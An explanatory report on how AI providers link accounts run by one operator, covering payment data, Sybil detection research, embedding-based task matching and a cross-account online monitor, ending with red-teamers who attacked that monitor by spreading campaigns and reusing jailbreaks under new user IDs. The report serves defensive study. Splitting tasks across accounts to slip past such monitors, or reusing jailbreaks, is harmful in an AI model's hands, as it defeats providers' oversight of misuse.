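Cloud platforms create another gap in payment data. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon bills the customer and Anthropic does not see the card. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude through a pool of Amazon accounts with promotional credit. The reseller had 872 active users, who paid in cryptocurrency. Amazon might be able to connect the pooled accounts through their billing details, but it would have no payment record for the users. Okta, which sells sign-up security, probably found only a small part of this market.

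### One card, many people

Families, schools and employers often pay for several people with one card. A provider that treats everyone on the card as one person merges them wrongly, and the risk grows with the number of accounts. If a school's card pays for hundreds of accounts, they may together request every piece of a phishing kit by chance, as a large organisation's accounts might.

A single account can also contain several people's activity. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations", relays for Chinese customers, some of which divide one $200 subscription among several users. The customers pay the station through WeChat or Alipay, so Anthropic sees at most the card that the station or its supplier used.

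### One person, many cards

An operator can also look like many payers by using virtual or prepaid cards. Radar can identify some virtual card brands from the first digits of the card number, but many honest customers use such cards to control spending or to keep their main card number private.

Stolen cards cause both errors. An operator who uses ten of them looks like ten payers, and any cardholder who also has an account may appear to be connected to the operator. Qian reports that some of the accounts behind transfer stations are paid for with stolen or fraudulent cards, at effectively no cost to the reseller, though nobody knows how many accounts this involves.

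Payment methods therefore do little to make splitting harder for a determined operator. Some large operators still reuse them across accounts, as Anthropic reported of DeepSeek's distillation campaign.

### Where payment was a narrow point

The best evidence that payment can be a weak point in a large abusive network comes from research on spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced everything a spammer needed to turn an email into money, including the web domain, the server and the bank.

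The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They visited a large sample of the sites and grouped those with similar pages. About 365 million of the addresses led to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, and 45 sales programmes ran these shops and paid spammers a commission. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of them, and 56 went through.

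Each authorised purchase revealed the acquiring bank, which receives the money for the seller. The purchases went through only 13 banks, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95 percent of the spam for these goods. That percentage measures spam volume, not sales. It is also based on the assumption that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions.

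Banks were also the hardest part of a spam operation to replace. A single company had registered almost 40 percent of the spam domains, but a spammer could buy another domain for less than a dollar. Setting up a new account to receive card payments took days or weeks.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, studied what happened when brand owners attacked this weak point. Over two years, the researchers tried to place 676 orders with 40 programmes that sold medicines or counterfeit software, and completed 429 of them through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints that brand owners made to the card networks about particular sellers' accounts during this time.

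They looked at seller accounts that were no longer in use and recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from the same programme.

| Next purchase from the programme | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly pushed programmes to other banks. The share of accounts with no further successful purchase was only slightly higher after a complaint. The difference was larger for software sellers, at 6 of 16 accounts with a complaint and 8 of 44 without one, but these numbers are small.

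Messages from the sellers are better evidence that the software trade collapsed. One forum participant wrote that all the counterfeit-software programmes had closed. A large software manufacturer had pursued every programme and every new account the programmes opened, whereas complaints about medicines were less thorough. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products. Moving to another bank was also expensive, because the old bank could keep the money it had withheld, often more than $1 million.

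### Paying is easier than being paid

These results do not carry over directly to AI accounts, because the spam programmes were sellers and a person who misuses an AI service is usually a buyer. A buyer only needs a working card, while a seller has to receive money from thousands of strangers for months. The seller's bank is liable if those customers demand refunds, so it checks high-risk sellers carefully and commonly holds back 10 percent of their revenue for 90 to 180 days.

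Levchenko and colleagues used a new prepaid card for every purchase they made in their research. An operator who pays for five AI accounts could similarly use a different card for each.

The sellers had a problem like an AI provider's because they wanted to recognise investigators who used many cards. Some refused cards from particular issuing banks, which forced McCoy and colleagues to work with several issuers. Others telephoned buyers or demanded identity documents. After one programme began asking new customers for photo ID, a marketer who sent it customers complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Weak links between cards, such as a shared issuing bank, can make it harder to use many cards, but strict checks also drive away honest buyers.

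Payment is more likely to be a bottleneck for resellers of AI access, because their own customers have to pay them. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) studied the leaked records of a service that attacked websites for a fee. When researchers and law enforcement disrupted its PayPal payments, the service turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch. Disrupting regulated payments may work less well against AI resellers that have always taken cryptocurrency, since their customers are already used to it.

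An AI provider cannot see what a reseller's customers pay, so it would have to make test purchases, as the brand owners did, and could then complain to the payment company. It could also send a recognisable request through the reseller and search its own logs for the account that carried it. This would reveal one of the reseller's accounts even if every account had a different card. But resellers may learn to spot test purchases. McCoy (2016) describes how payment processors for counterfeit sellers shared blacklists to filter out such purchases.

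### When to review or restrict accounts together

A shared card fingerprint justifies a joint review once one of the accounts shows signs of misuse. Without such signs, the provider would mostly be examining the accounts of families and employers. If the card pays for hundreds of accounts, the reviewer should start with those whose activity resembles the suspicious account's. A shared issuing bank or billing address is too weak a link to justify a review unless the accounts share several such details.

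A provider needs evidence that accounts are working together before restricting them jointly. Suppose it has banned 100 accounts, each of which shares a card with one other account (these figures are invented). In 70 cases the other account belongs to the same operator, and in 30 it belongs to a relative, a colleague or the victim of card theft. Banning all the linked accounts would punish 30 innocent people.

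Now suppose that half of the operators' other accounts contain another part of the same harmful project, and that an innocent account has a 1 percent chance of appearing to contain one. If the provider restricts only the accounts with a matching part, it stops 35 of the operators' accounts and, on average, 0.3 innocent ones. The operators' remaining 35 accounts stay open, but the provider can keep them under review.

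In the phishing kit example, accounts 1, 2 and 3 share a card, and each holds a different piece of a kit aimed at the same company's staff portal. The shared card and the matching pieces are together enough to restrict all three. The card gives no reason to restrict accounts 4 and 5, which the provider would have to connect in another way.

Milder measures need less evidence. A provider can refuse a second free trial on the same card without suspecting any misuse, because a family member who is wrongly refused loses little.

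If the card or the account is stolen, the provider should stop the charges without treating the owner as an accomplice. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports a $25,000 bill for usage a software architect never authorised. According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, some AI providers respond to account theft by logging the user out and removing the stored card, which limits the victim's losses without closing the account.

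## How are accounts run by one operator grouped together?

Grouping by payment card splits the phishing operator's accounts into two groups (accounts 1 to 3, and accounts 4 and 5). To join them, a provider has to combine payment records with other linking signals, such as devices, network addresses and the timing of requests. Researchers developed most of these methods for peer-to-peer networks and social media, which had trouble with Sybil accounts (many accounts run by one operator) long before AI services did.

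### Why one person can pass as many

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies systems in which computers store data or do work for one another with no central authority. Such a system often gives the same job to several computers in case one of them is dishonest. This precaution fails if a single machine answers under several names.

A computer in this system can't see who is behind a name, but it can require proof of effort, such as the solution to a hard puzzle. Douceur proved that this only limits the problem. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 50 puzzles at once and pass as 50 members. Everyone also has to solve their puzzles at the same time, because an attacker who can solve them one after another can collect names without limit. Letting existing members vouch for new ones fails too, because an attacker with enough accepted names can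 use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that such attacks are always possible without a central authority to tie each identity to one entity, except under conditions that no large system can meet.

An AI provider is a central authority because it issues every account, but it usually doesn't know who is behind each one. Many sign-up checks don't stop one person from opening several accounts. Someone who passes an email check today can pass it again tomorrow under another name. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification could eliminate this problem, but that someone must ensure each person gets only one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also discover and revoke lost and stolen identities. For customers who haven't passed an ID check, OpenAI and Anthropic have to infer which accounts the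 same operator runs.

### Using friendships to find fake accounts

On a social network, an operator can create any number of accounts but can't force real people to accept their friend requests. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, built a detector called SybilRank on this assumption. It works on the friendship graph, a map of who is friends with whom:

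1. Staff pick some accounts that they have confirmed are real, and SybilRank divides a fixed amount of "trust" among them.
2. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends.
3. SybilRank stops after a small number of rounds, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and ranks the accounts.

If a real user has 100 friends and one of them is fake, the fake account gets only 1 percent of that user's trust in each round. The process has to stop early, because after enough rounds every account would have the same trust per friend.

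The researchers ran SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million accounts. Staff inspected random samples from the bottom of the ranking. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90 percent of the lowest 200,000, while only about 5 percent of the accounts that users reported were fake. Just above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50 percent and then to 10 percent, because fake accounts with many real friends ranked high. Tuenti kept the total number of fakes confidential, so SybilRank's recall is unknown. Boshmaf (2016) reported that a successor, Íntegro, achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. Íntegro also predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes.

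Detectors of this kind can mistake isolated honest users for fakes. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared four earlier systems and found that, despite their different algorithms, all of them ranked accounts by how well they were connected to a trusted account. The paper then tested detection on artificial networks in which the honest users were gradually separated into two communities, while the number of users and friendships stayed the same. As the communities separated, the detectors' AUC fell close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, because honest users in the community without the trusted account became as hard to reach from it as the fakes were. In eight real networks, AUC also tended to be lower where communities were stronger, with a correlation of −0.81.

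SybilRank reduces this problem by starting from trusted accounts in every large community. But it still works only if fake accounts have few friendships with real users, and evidence from the Chinese social network Renren casts doubt on that. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70 percent of about 650,000 fake accounts there had no friendship with any other fake account. The operators had sent friend requests to popular users, who were more likely to accept strangers. About 65,000 of the fake accounts formed one connected group, but the dates of their friendships indicated that this had happened by accident.

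Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues replied that Tuenti was different because people could join only by invitation, so every fake account was linked to at least its inviter. They also pointed out that SybilRank doesn't need fake accounts to be friends with each other. These points answer part of the objection, but in a sample of Renren accounts, people accepted 26 percent of friend requests from fake accounts, against 79 percent of those from ordinary users. An operator who sends enough requests can therefore still collect many real friends, and SybilRank tends to miss fake accounts that have many real friends.

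AI services can't use these methods directly, because their customers don't befriend one another. They might instead compare what accounts do and when. On Renren, fake accounts with no friendships between them still promoted the same spam blogs, and Yang and colleagues connected them by the similarity and timing of what they shared.

### From shared traces to a cluster

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method for grouping accounts by what they have in common. They applied it to Twitter, but an AI provider could follow the same steps:

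1. List every account against its traces, such as cards, devices, network addresses or times of activity.
2. Give rare traces more weight than common ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Keep only the strong links.
5. Treat each set of connected accounts as a cluster.

Suppose a service has a million accounts. One operator runs accounts A, B and C, and an unrelated student runs account D.

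| Account | Card | Device | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 | Device 1 | Home 1 |
| B | Card 1 | Device 2 | Home 2 |
| C | Card 2 | Device 2 | Campus |
| D | Card 3 | Device 3 | Campus |

The campus network serves 5,000 accounts. Card 1 and device 2 each appear on two accounts, and the other traces on only one.

A common weight for a trace is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts on the service and *n* is the number that have the trace. Device 2 gets a weight of ln(1,000,000/2), or 13.1, and the campus network gets ln(1,000,000/5,000), or 5.3. A trace found on only one account gets 13.8.

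The provider can then compare accounts by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with identical traces. To calculate it, the provider squares the weight of each trace the two accounts share, adds up the squares, and divides by the product of the accounts' lengths. An account's length is the square root of the sum of all its squared weights. For C and D this gives 5.3² / (19.8 × 20.2), or 0.07.

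| Pair | Shared trace | Similarity if all traces count equally | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Card 1 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| B and C | Device 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| C and D | Campus network | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If the provider keeps links above 0.2, the weighted version correctly puts A, B and C in one cluster. Without weights, the campus link is as strong as the device match and connects C to everyone else on campus, including D, so the cluster would contain 5,002 accounts.

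The low weight is justified because sharing a campus network is almost no evidence that two accounts have the same operator. Even if the operator had ten more accounts on campus, a randomly chosen account there would have only a 0.2 percent chance of being one of them.

A rare match doesn't always point to a single operator, because two siblings who share a laptop produce the same match as an operator with two accounts. The formula can also miss large operators. If 300 accounts used one device and had nothing else in common, the device's weight would fall to 8.1 and the similarity between any two of the accounts to 0.15, so the provider would discard the links, even though 300 accounts on one device are more suspicious than two. The provider should therefore compare the number of accounts on a device with what is normal for devices, and lower the weight only for things that strangers routinely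 share.

*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (Bartnicki and Chudziak, 2026) tested the effect of removing common traces altogether. The study compared wallets, or Ethereum accounts, by their patterns of activity. It left out dealings with programs that were either very widely used or typical of one type of user, about a quarter of all transactions. In one version of the test, the gap in similarity between pairs of Sybil wallets and pairs of ordinary wallets grew from 0.12 to 0.23. But accuracy didn't rise in any version where it was reported both before and after the removal. In the fullest version, it was 71 percent before and 70 percent after.

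### How a chain pulls in a stranger

Suppose the provider sets its threshold at 0.05 to catch more operators. It now keeps all three links: A to B by card, B to C by device, and C to D by campus network. This puts the student's account, D, in the same cluster as A, although the two accounts have no trace in common.

Errors build up along a chain of links. If each link has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, every link in a chain of three is right 73 percent of the time, and every link in a chain of ten only 35 percent. The campus link in this example is far less likely to be right, and one such link is enough to join a correct cluster to thousands of unrelated accounts.

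Chains also link accounts that a direct comparison would miss, so a provider can't just ban them. If the phishing operator had used one device for accounts 3 and 4, that match would join the two cards' accounts into a complete group of five, even though accounts 1 and 5 share nothing. Stricter rules would also miss connections in the four-account example. If every account in a cluster had to resemble every other, D would be excluded, but A and C would be separated because they have no trace in common. If each link required two shared traces, all four accounts would be separate.

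Ignoring traces shared by more than, say, 50 accounts would work better here, since it removes only the campus link. The provider could also reduce suspicion with distance, much as SybilRank spreads trust. If it has confirmed misuse on A, it can give A a score of 1 and multiply by the similarity at each step. B then gets 0.32, C gets 0.12 and D gets 0.008. These scores aren't probabilities, but an analyst can use them to decide to look at B first and leave D alone unless other evidence turns up.

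### SynchroTrap at Facebook and Instagram

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the largest published test of this approach. Its system, SynchroTrap, looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. In one case, 450 accounts uploaded spam photos for diet pills over a week while switching among a small set of network addresses. Cao and colleagues suggest that an operator's accounts act in step because the operator has a limited number of machines and customers set deadlines, such as a certain number of "likes" within a few days.

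SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a Facebook page or a network address, and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then calculates the Jaccard similarity of each pair of accounts, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one account uploads ten photos, another uploads eight, and six from each match, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 0.5. SynchroTrap links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold and groups connected accounts into clusters. Facebook did not allow the researchers to publish the thresholds.

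This design can produce the same chains as in the four-account example. Some network addresses had more than 100,000 Facebook users a day, so grouping accounts by address alone would have merged many strangers. SynchroTrap guards against this by also requiring the accounts' timing to match over a sustained period. It also discards clusters below a minimum size, which Facebook's security team set at 200 accounts because almost every account in larger clusters turned out to be malicious.

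In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples to estimate precision.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following people on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
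| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Even 99 percent precision implies that about 7,300 of the accounts caught liking pages were innocent. The study does not report recall because nobody knew how many malicious accounts existed. But Facebook's existing defences had caught only about 12 percent of the accounts that SynchroTrap found, so grouping did find accounts that other methods had missed.

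Many of the accounts belonged to victims. Among the reviewed accounts that installed malicious apps, malware had compromised 43 percent, and operators had obtained another 21 percent by tricking people. Only 29 percent were fake accounts. Accounts in a cluster can thus be under one operator's control but belong to different people. Facebook sent the accounts tests such as CAPTCHAs and reversed the cluster's matching actions, which did less harm to owners than a ban would have.

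SynchroTrap's minimum cluster size would exclude much of the misuse in Anthropic's reports. The Bangladeshi news operation had 29 accounts and the Iranian operator had 16 organisations. Lowering the minimum would admit more clusters of families and colleagues. Even with a lower minimum, SynchroTrap might miss the phishing operator, because a person who works by hand may use one account after another, so that no two are active in the same hour.

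Cao, Yang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one object without being similar enough to form a cluster. For a week divided into hours, the limit is about 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to offer much practical reassurance. The stronger argument is that an operator who spreads the same work over more time or more machines earns less from it.

### Five kinds of coordination on Twitter

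Pacheco and colleagues tried their method on five Twitter datasets, using a different kind of trace in each. They excluded accounts with too little activity to compare, and in three cases kept only the strongest links.

| Shared trace | Data | Minimum activity | Links kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account names used in turn | Log of a bot-checking service | 10 log entries | All | 7,879 accounts that shared names |
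| Images | Hong Kong protests | 5 posts with images | Top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters |
| Hashtags in the same order | 2018 US midterm elections | 5 posts and 5 hashtags a day | All | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | 10 retweets | Top 0.5% | One cluster for the group and one against |
| Half-hours of activity | 25 cryptocurrencies | 8 posts | Top 0.5% | Groups promoting coins, along with spam and advertising |

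An account that changes its Twitter name can look harmless by itself, because people do this for ordinary reasons. But six accounts passed seven names among themselves, some of which sounded pro-Trump and others anti-Trump, and appeared to be collecting political donations from both sides. In two of three cases, most of the coordinated accounts also had scores typical of humans on a bot detector, so a platform that looked only for automation would have missed them.

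There is less evidence for this method's accuracy than for SynchroTrap's. The researchers estimated precision by labelling accounts by hand in the image, retweet and timing cases. Precision was high for retweets but low for timing, where many of the accounts were coordinated but unrelated to cryptocurrency. The researchers also used these labels to study how the minimum activity level affected precision, and they chose the minimums to limit false positives, so precision may be lower on new data. They did not measure recall.

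Keeping a fixed percentage of links, such as the top 0.5 percent, also means that some links are kept even on a day when nobody is coordinating. For future work, Pacheco and colleagues propose shuffling the traces among accounts at random, many times, and keeping only links stronger than the shuffled data would produce. An AI provider could do the same, but it would need to shuffle within groups such as campuses and companies. Otherwise, ordinary classmates would look surprisingly similar compared with a random pair of customers.

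### Judging the network instead of the post

Once a platform has a cluster, it has to decide whether the accounts have broken a rule. A rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour, a term Facebook popularised in 2018, is about conduct. The platform has to show coordination and deception, but not that any particular post is false or harmful.

For example, fifty volunteers might post the same petition under their own names, and an advertising agency might post it through fifty invented people. A moderator who judged the posts one by one would treat them alike. Under this rule, only the agency's network is in violation, and the platform can remove all fifty accounts even if everything in the petition is true. A person with one account under a false name isn't part of a network, and platforms handle impersonation under other rules.

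For an AI provider, the counterpart would be a ban on spreading requests over several accounts to evade enforcement, like the law against structuring. An AI customer with five invented names would mainly mislead the provider, however, whereas fake social media accounts mislead the public. An operator can also deceive the public from one honestly registered AI account, as the French advertising agency did with its commenting accounts on X. To catch that, the provider would have to read what the customer was making.

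People sometimes open extra accounts for honest reasons. Yang and colleagues excluded several kinds of these accounts from their definition of Sybils, including those opened under a pseudonym for privacy, on behalf of young children, or to keep work and personal life apart. A rule against all multiple accounts would catch these people, so the rule has to consider what the accounts are for.

### Activists, fans and hired accounts

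Researchers disagree about what coordination proves. SynchroTrap treats a large enough cluster as malicious. Pacheco and colleagues say their method cannot establish intent or authenticity, since people in social movements also coordinate their hashtags. Their results support this. The Hong Kong data contained one cluster in favour of the protests and two against. The largest hashtag group on one day of the midterm data had 404 accounts, all using an app called Backfire Trump that posted messages supporting gun control on its users' behalf. One of the smallest was a pair of accounts sharing an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates.

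Researchers use similar methods to study honest movements. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, cites a measure of synchronisation for grassroots activism and a study of communities formed around a protest. A pop group's fans can look like accounts run by one operator when they agree to post the same hashtag at a set hour.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when we consider what the accounts were doing. Groups of more than 200 honest people seldom like the same obscure pages within the same hour, week after week, but honest people often share the same political images and slogans. Coordination is therefore good evidence of abuse only when there are few innocent reasons for it.

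On an AI service, 200 students doing the same exercise in the same hour from one campus would meet SynchroTrap's minimum size, but their other requests that week would distinguish them from accounts run by one operator. Suppose each student sends 100 requests, including ten for the exercise that match the other students' requests. The Jaccard similarity between two students is 10/190, or 0.05. For two accounts that an operator uses almost entirely for one job, with 90 matches out of 100 requests each, it is 90/110, or 0.82. The comparison fails for students who opened their accounts just for the course, so the provider would still have to ask what the exercise was.

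*A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites research showing that activists can unknowingly serve a state's covert operation by spreading its material. A platform that removes the whole cluster of accounts also removes these sincere participants.

Companies can check whether accounts share devices, cards or logins, while outside researchers usually see only public posts. Such links are better evidence of common control than shared opinions, but accounts without them may still belong in one group. The members of the exiled Iranian opposition movement in Anthropic's report, for example, were presumably different people. A rule based on coordination and deception could have covered them, but one limited to accounts under one person's control would not.

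### Does AI-written text hide the links?

The simplest way to connect accounts is to find identical text, but language models make this less reliable. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, note that the models have made it easier to produce unique, personalised abuse on a large scale. This is a general observation, not a measurement of how many linked accounts now escape detection.

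Pacheco and colleagues anticipated the problem when the best-known text generator was GPT-2, which is much weaker than today's models. They argued that reworded posts would probably keep the same hashtags, because the campaign would still be trying to reach the same audience. The order of the hashtags did connect 404 accounts in a day for the Backfire Trump app, which they cite as an example of software that posts paraphrased text. This gives their argument some support, but the app wasn't designed to avoid detection, and a covert operator could tell a current model to vary the hashtags too.

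Bartnicki and Chudziak tested behavioural comparison on wallets, which offer no prose to analyse. They turned each wallet's history into a string of symbols for the gaps between transactions, the functions it used and how the transactions ran. They then measured how well two strings compressed together. If two histories each compress to 1,000 bytes and the pair compresses to 1,200, the second adds little new information, and their distance is (1,200 − 1,000) / 1,000, or 0.2. Two unrelated histories might compress to 1,900 bytes together, for a distance of 0.9.

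On average, about 75 percent of a Sybil wallet's ten nearest neighbours were also Sybils, but so were a third of all wallets in the sample. If the method improved the odds by the same factor on a service where 0.2 percent of accounts belonged to operators, only about one neighbour in 80 would belong to an operator. The test also counted any Sybil wallet as a correct match, whoever ran it, so it shows that scripted wallets resemble each other but not that the same operator controls them.

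When the researchers added artificial noise to half of the Sybil wallets' activity, recall fell only from 100 to 98 percent. That result is probably too favourable, because perfect recall without noise is hard to reconcile with 70 percent accuracy in the main test unless the altered wallets could match their own originals. A comparison over time is more informative. For 93 percent of Sybil wallets, the ten nearest neighbours from the same period included another Sybil, but the figure was 78 percent when the researchers compared later activity with other wallets' earlier activity. Operators' habits evidently change even when nobody adds noise, so a provider would need to keep updating its comparisons.

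None of these studies tests accounts whose operator uses a current language model to vary both text and behaviour. Rewording text does not change a shared payment card, device or network address, so links based on these should stay more reliable than links based on wording.

An AI provider may also have a better view of the text than a social media platform, because it sees the instructions that produced the posts and not just posts that all read differently. The Bangladeshi operator's fixed batch format would have been a usable way to link all the accounts, however much the stories varied. If an operator also rewords the instructions, the provider has to compare what the requests mean, which is harder than matching a template.

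## Can similar tasks be linked when nothing else is shared?

An operator can replace every card, device and network address, but still has to request the work through the new accounts. A provider can therefore group requests by the task they describe, called the task signature, without knowing who sent them. In the phishing kit example, the provider could use the staff portal to link all five accounts despite the two cards.

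### Comparing requests by meaning

The simplest task signature is repeated text. A provider can replace the parts that vary, such as names and dates, with placeholders, then look for accounts that send the same template. This suits fixed batches like those on the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts.

Template matching fails when the operator rewords the request. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of instructions planted in content that AI systems read, found that prompts with the same intent could be worded very differently. The study grouped the prompts by their embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

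Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the comparison (these values are invented):

| Request | Embedding | Similarity to the login page |
|---|---|---|
| Login page for the staff portal | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| Email asking staff to use the portal | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Menu for a wedding | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The last column is the cosine similarity. Each list is a vector of length 1, so the email's similarity is just 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

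The parts of a phishing kit may be less alike, because a login page and the code that stores stolen passwords do different jobs. Their embeddings may be close only if both requests mention the same portal. Embeddings are therefore better suited to linking repeated or closely related tasks, while Isak and Dressman's capability list is better suited to linking a set of different components.

### Earlier detectors for image classifiers

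Researchers first compared queries in this way to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector designed to catch people who copy a classifier by sending it many artificial images and training their own program on the labels. The detector measures how far each new image is from the client's earlier images with the same label. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary clients, but artificial images produce spikes, so the detector raises an alarm when the distances depart too far from a bell curve. It usually caught attacks within 120 to 550 queries, though one slower attack took more than 5,000.

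*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) addresses attackers who repeatedly make small changes to an image until the classifier mislabels it. The detector keeps each user's recent images and flags a new one if it is too close to several earlier ones. The provider closes the account at each detection, so the paper measures success by how many accounts an attacker would need.

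Both detectors analyze each account separately. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could evade theirs, and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) makes the same criticism of a more recent per-account detector.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each image with recent images from all accounts. It turns the image into a set of hashes that mostly stay the same when the image changes slightly, and checks them against the stored hashes of the earlier images. It detected most kinds of attack after two to six queries, and switching accounts did not help the attacker. The provider clears the stored hashes every day or two to save space, so the system cannot match queries further apart than that.

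These attacks require near-identical images, which ordinary users rarely send. People who split a task for a language model don't have to send near-identical requests, so a provider has to accept looser matches, which include more unrelated users. Evidence other than similarity can help. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that also checks how a classifier's answers change over a sequence of queries, and reports a false positive rate of 6 percent, against 42 percent for other leading detectors.

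### How the online monitor works

The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 compares requests to a language model across all accounts as they arrive:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. An embedding model turns the request and the conversation so far into an embedding.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
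4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and discards duplicates.
5. A second language model, the reviewer, reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. This happens only if the request's own score is fairly high or the cluster has gathered enough evidence.
6. The reviewer allows or refuses the request.

Suppose the provider refuses any request that scores 0.8 or more, and calls the reviewer when a cluster's three highest scores add up to more than 1.2. Three accounts then send related requests.

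| Account | Score | Cluster total | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Allowed |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | Allowed |
| C | 0.4 | 1.3 | The reviewer reads all three |

An ordinary monitor would have allowed all three requests. The online monitor does not automatically refuse account C's request either, because a total of 1.3 only triggers a review.

Adding up only the highest scores prevents a popular harmless task from triggering a review through sheer numbers. A thousand requests scoring 0.05 each would total 50, but the top three total only 0.15. The researchers also require several entries above a minimum score, so one very suspicious conversation cannot trigger the cluster rule alone.

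The reviewer is instructed to give more weight to attack steps that recur in different sessions than to repetition within one session. It is also instructed to refuse when several sessions together form a coherent attack, but not just because a prompt mentions software vulnerabilities. The reviewer sees session numbers but not who owns the sessions, so a security tester who spends ten sessions on one authorised job could look like ten people working on the same attack.

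Comparing requests with cluster centres keeps the system fast. With a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, each new request needs 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping everything from scratch could require comparing about 500 billion pairs. In the tests, about 99 percent of requests had almost no extra delay.

### Results in simulated traffic

The harmful conversations in the tests came from the researchers' split hacking exercises. The harmless ones were recorded runs of AI agents that write code or use websites. The researchers tested 50 attack tasks, five times each, with a new sample of harmless conversations every time.

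| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Online | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Online | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Combining evidence across accounts helped. To catch 85 percent of campaigns at a ratio of a hundred to one, the online monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary monitor.

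The remaining false positives would be a serious problem on a live service. At a rate of 1.47 percent, 14,700 of every million harmless conversations would include a refusal. If refusals were independent, a customer with 100 harmless conversations in a month would have a 77 percent chance of being refused at least once.

A provider might do better than this with a different policy. The researchers treated all hacking exercises as forbidden so they could test realistic attacks, and they acknowledged in their instructions to the reviewer that this may block legitimate defensive work. They also used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, to score requests and review clusters. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes at both.

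But live traffic would also be harder. Even one harmful conversation for every hundred harmless ones is a high concentration of misuse. Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Their published figures don't show how quickly, because the false positive rates differ between the tests with ten and a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one. Recorded agent runs also probably contain fewer groups of strangers doing the same suspicious-looking work than a real service does.

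### Six people try to get past the monitor

For two months, six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and they made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found that one campaign could fall into several neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous entries stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false alarms. In response, the researchers removed duplicates and showed the reviewer only the most suspicious entries.

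The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Testers reused versions of the same jailbreak after changing user IDs, so the reviewer could see several versions together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. More activity within a single conversation helped only at the beginning.

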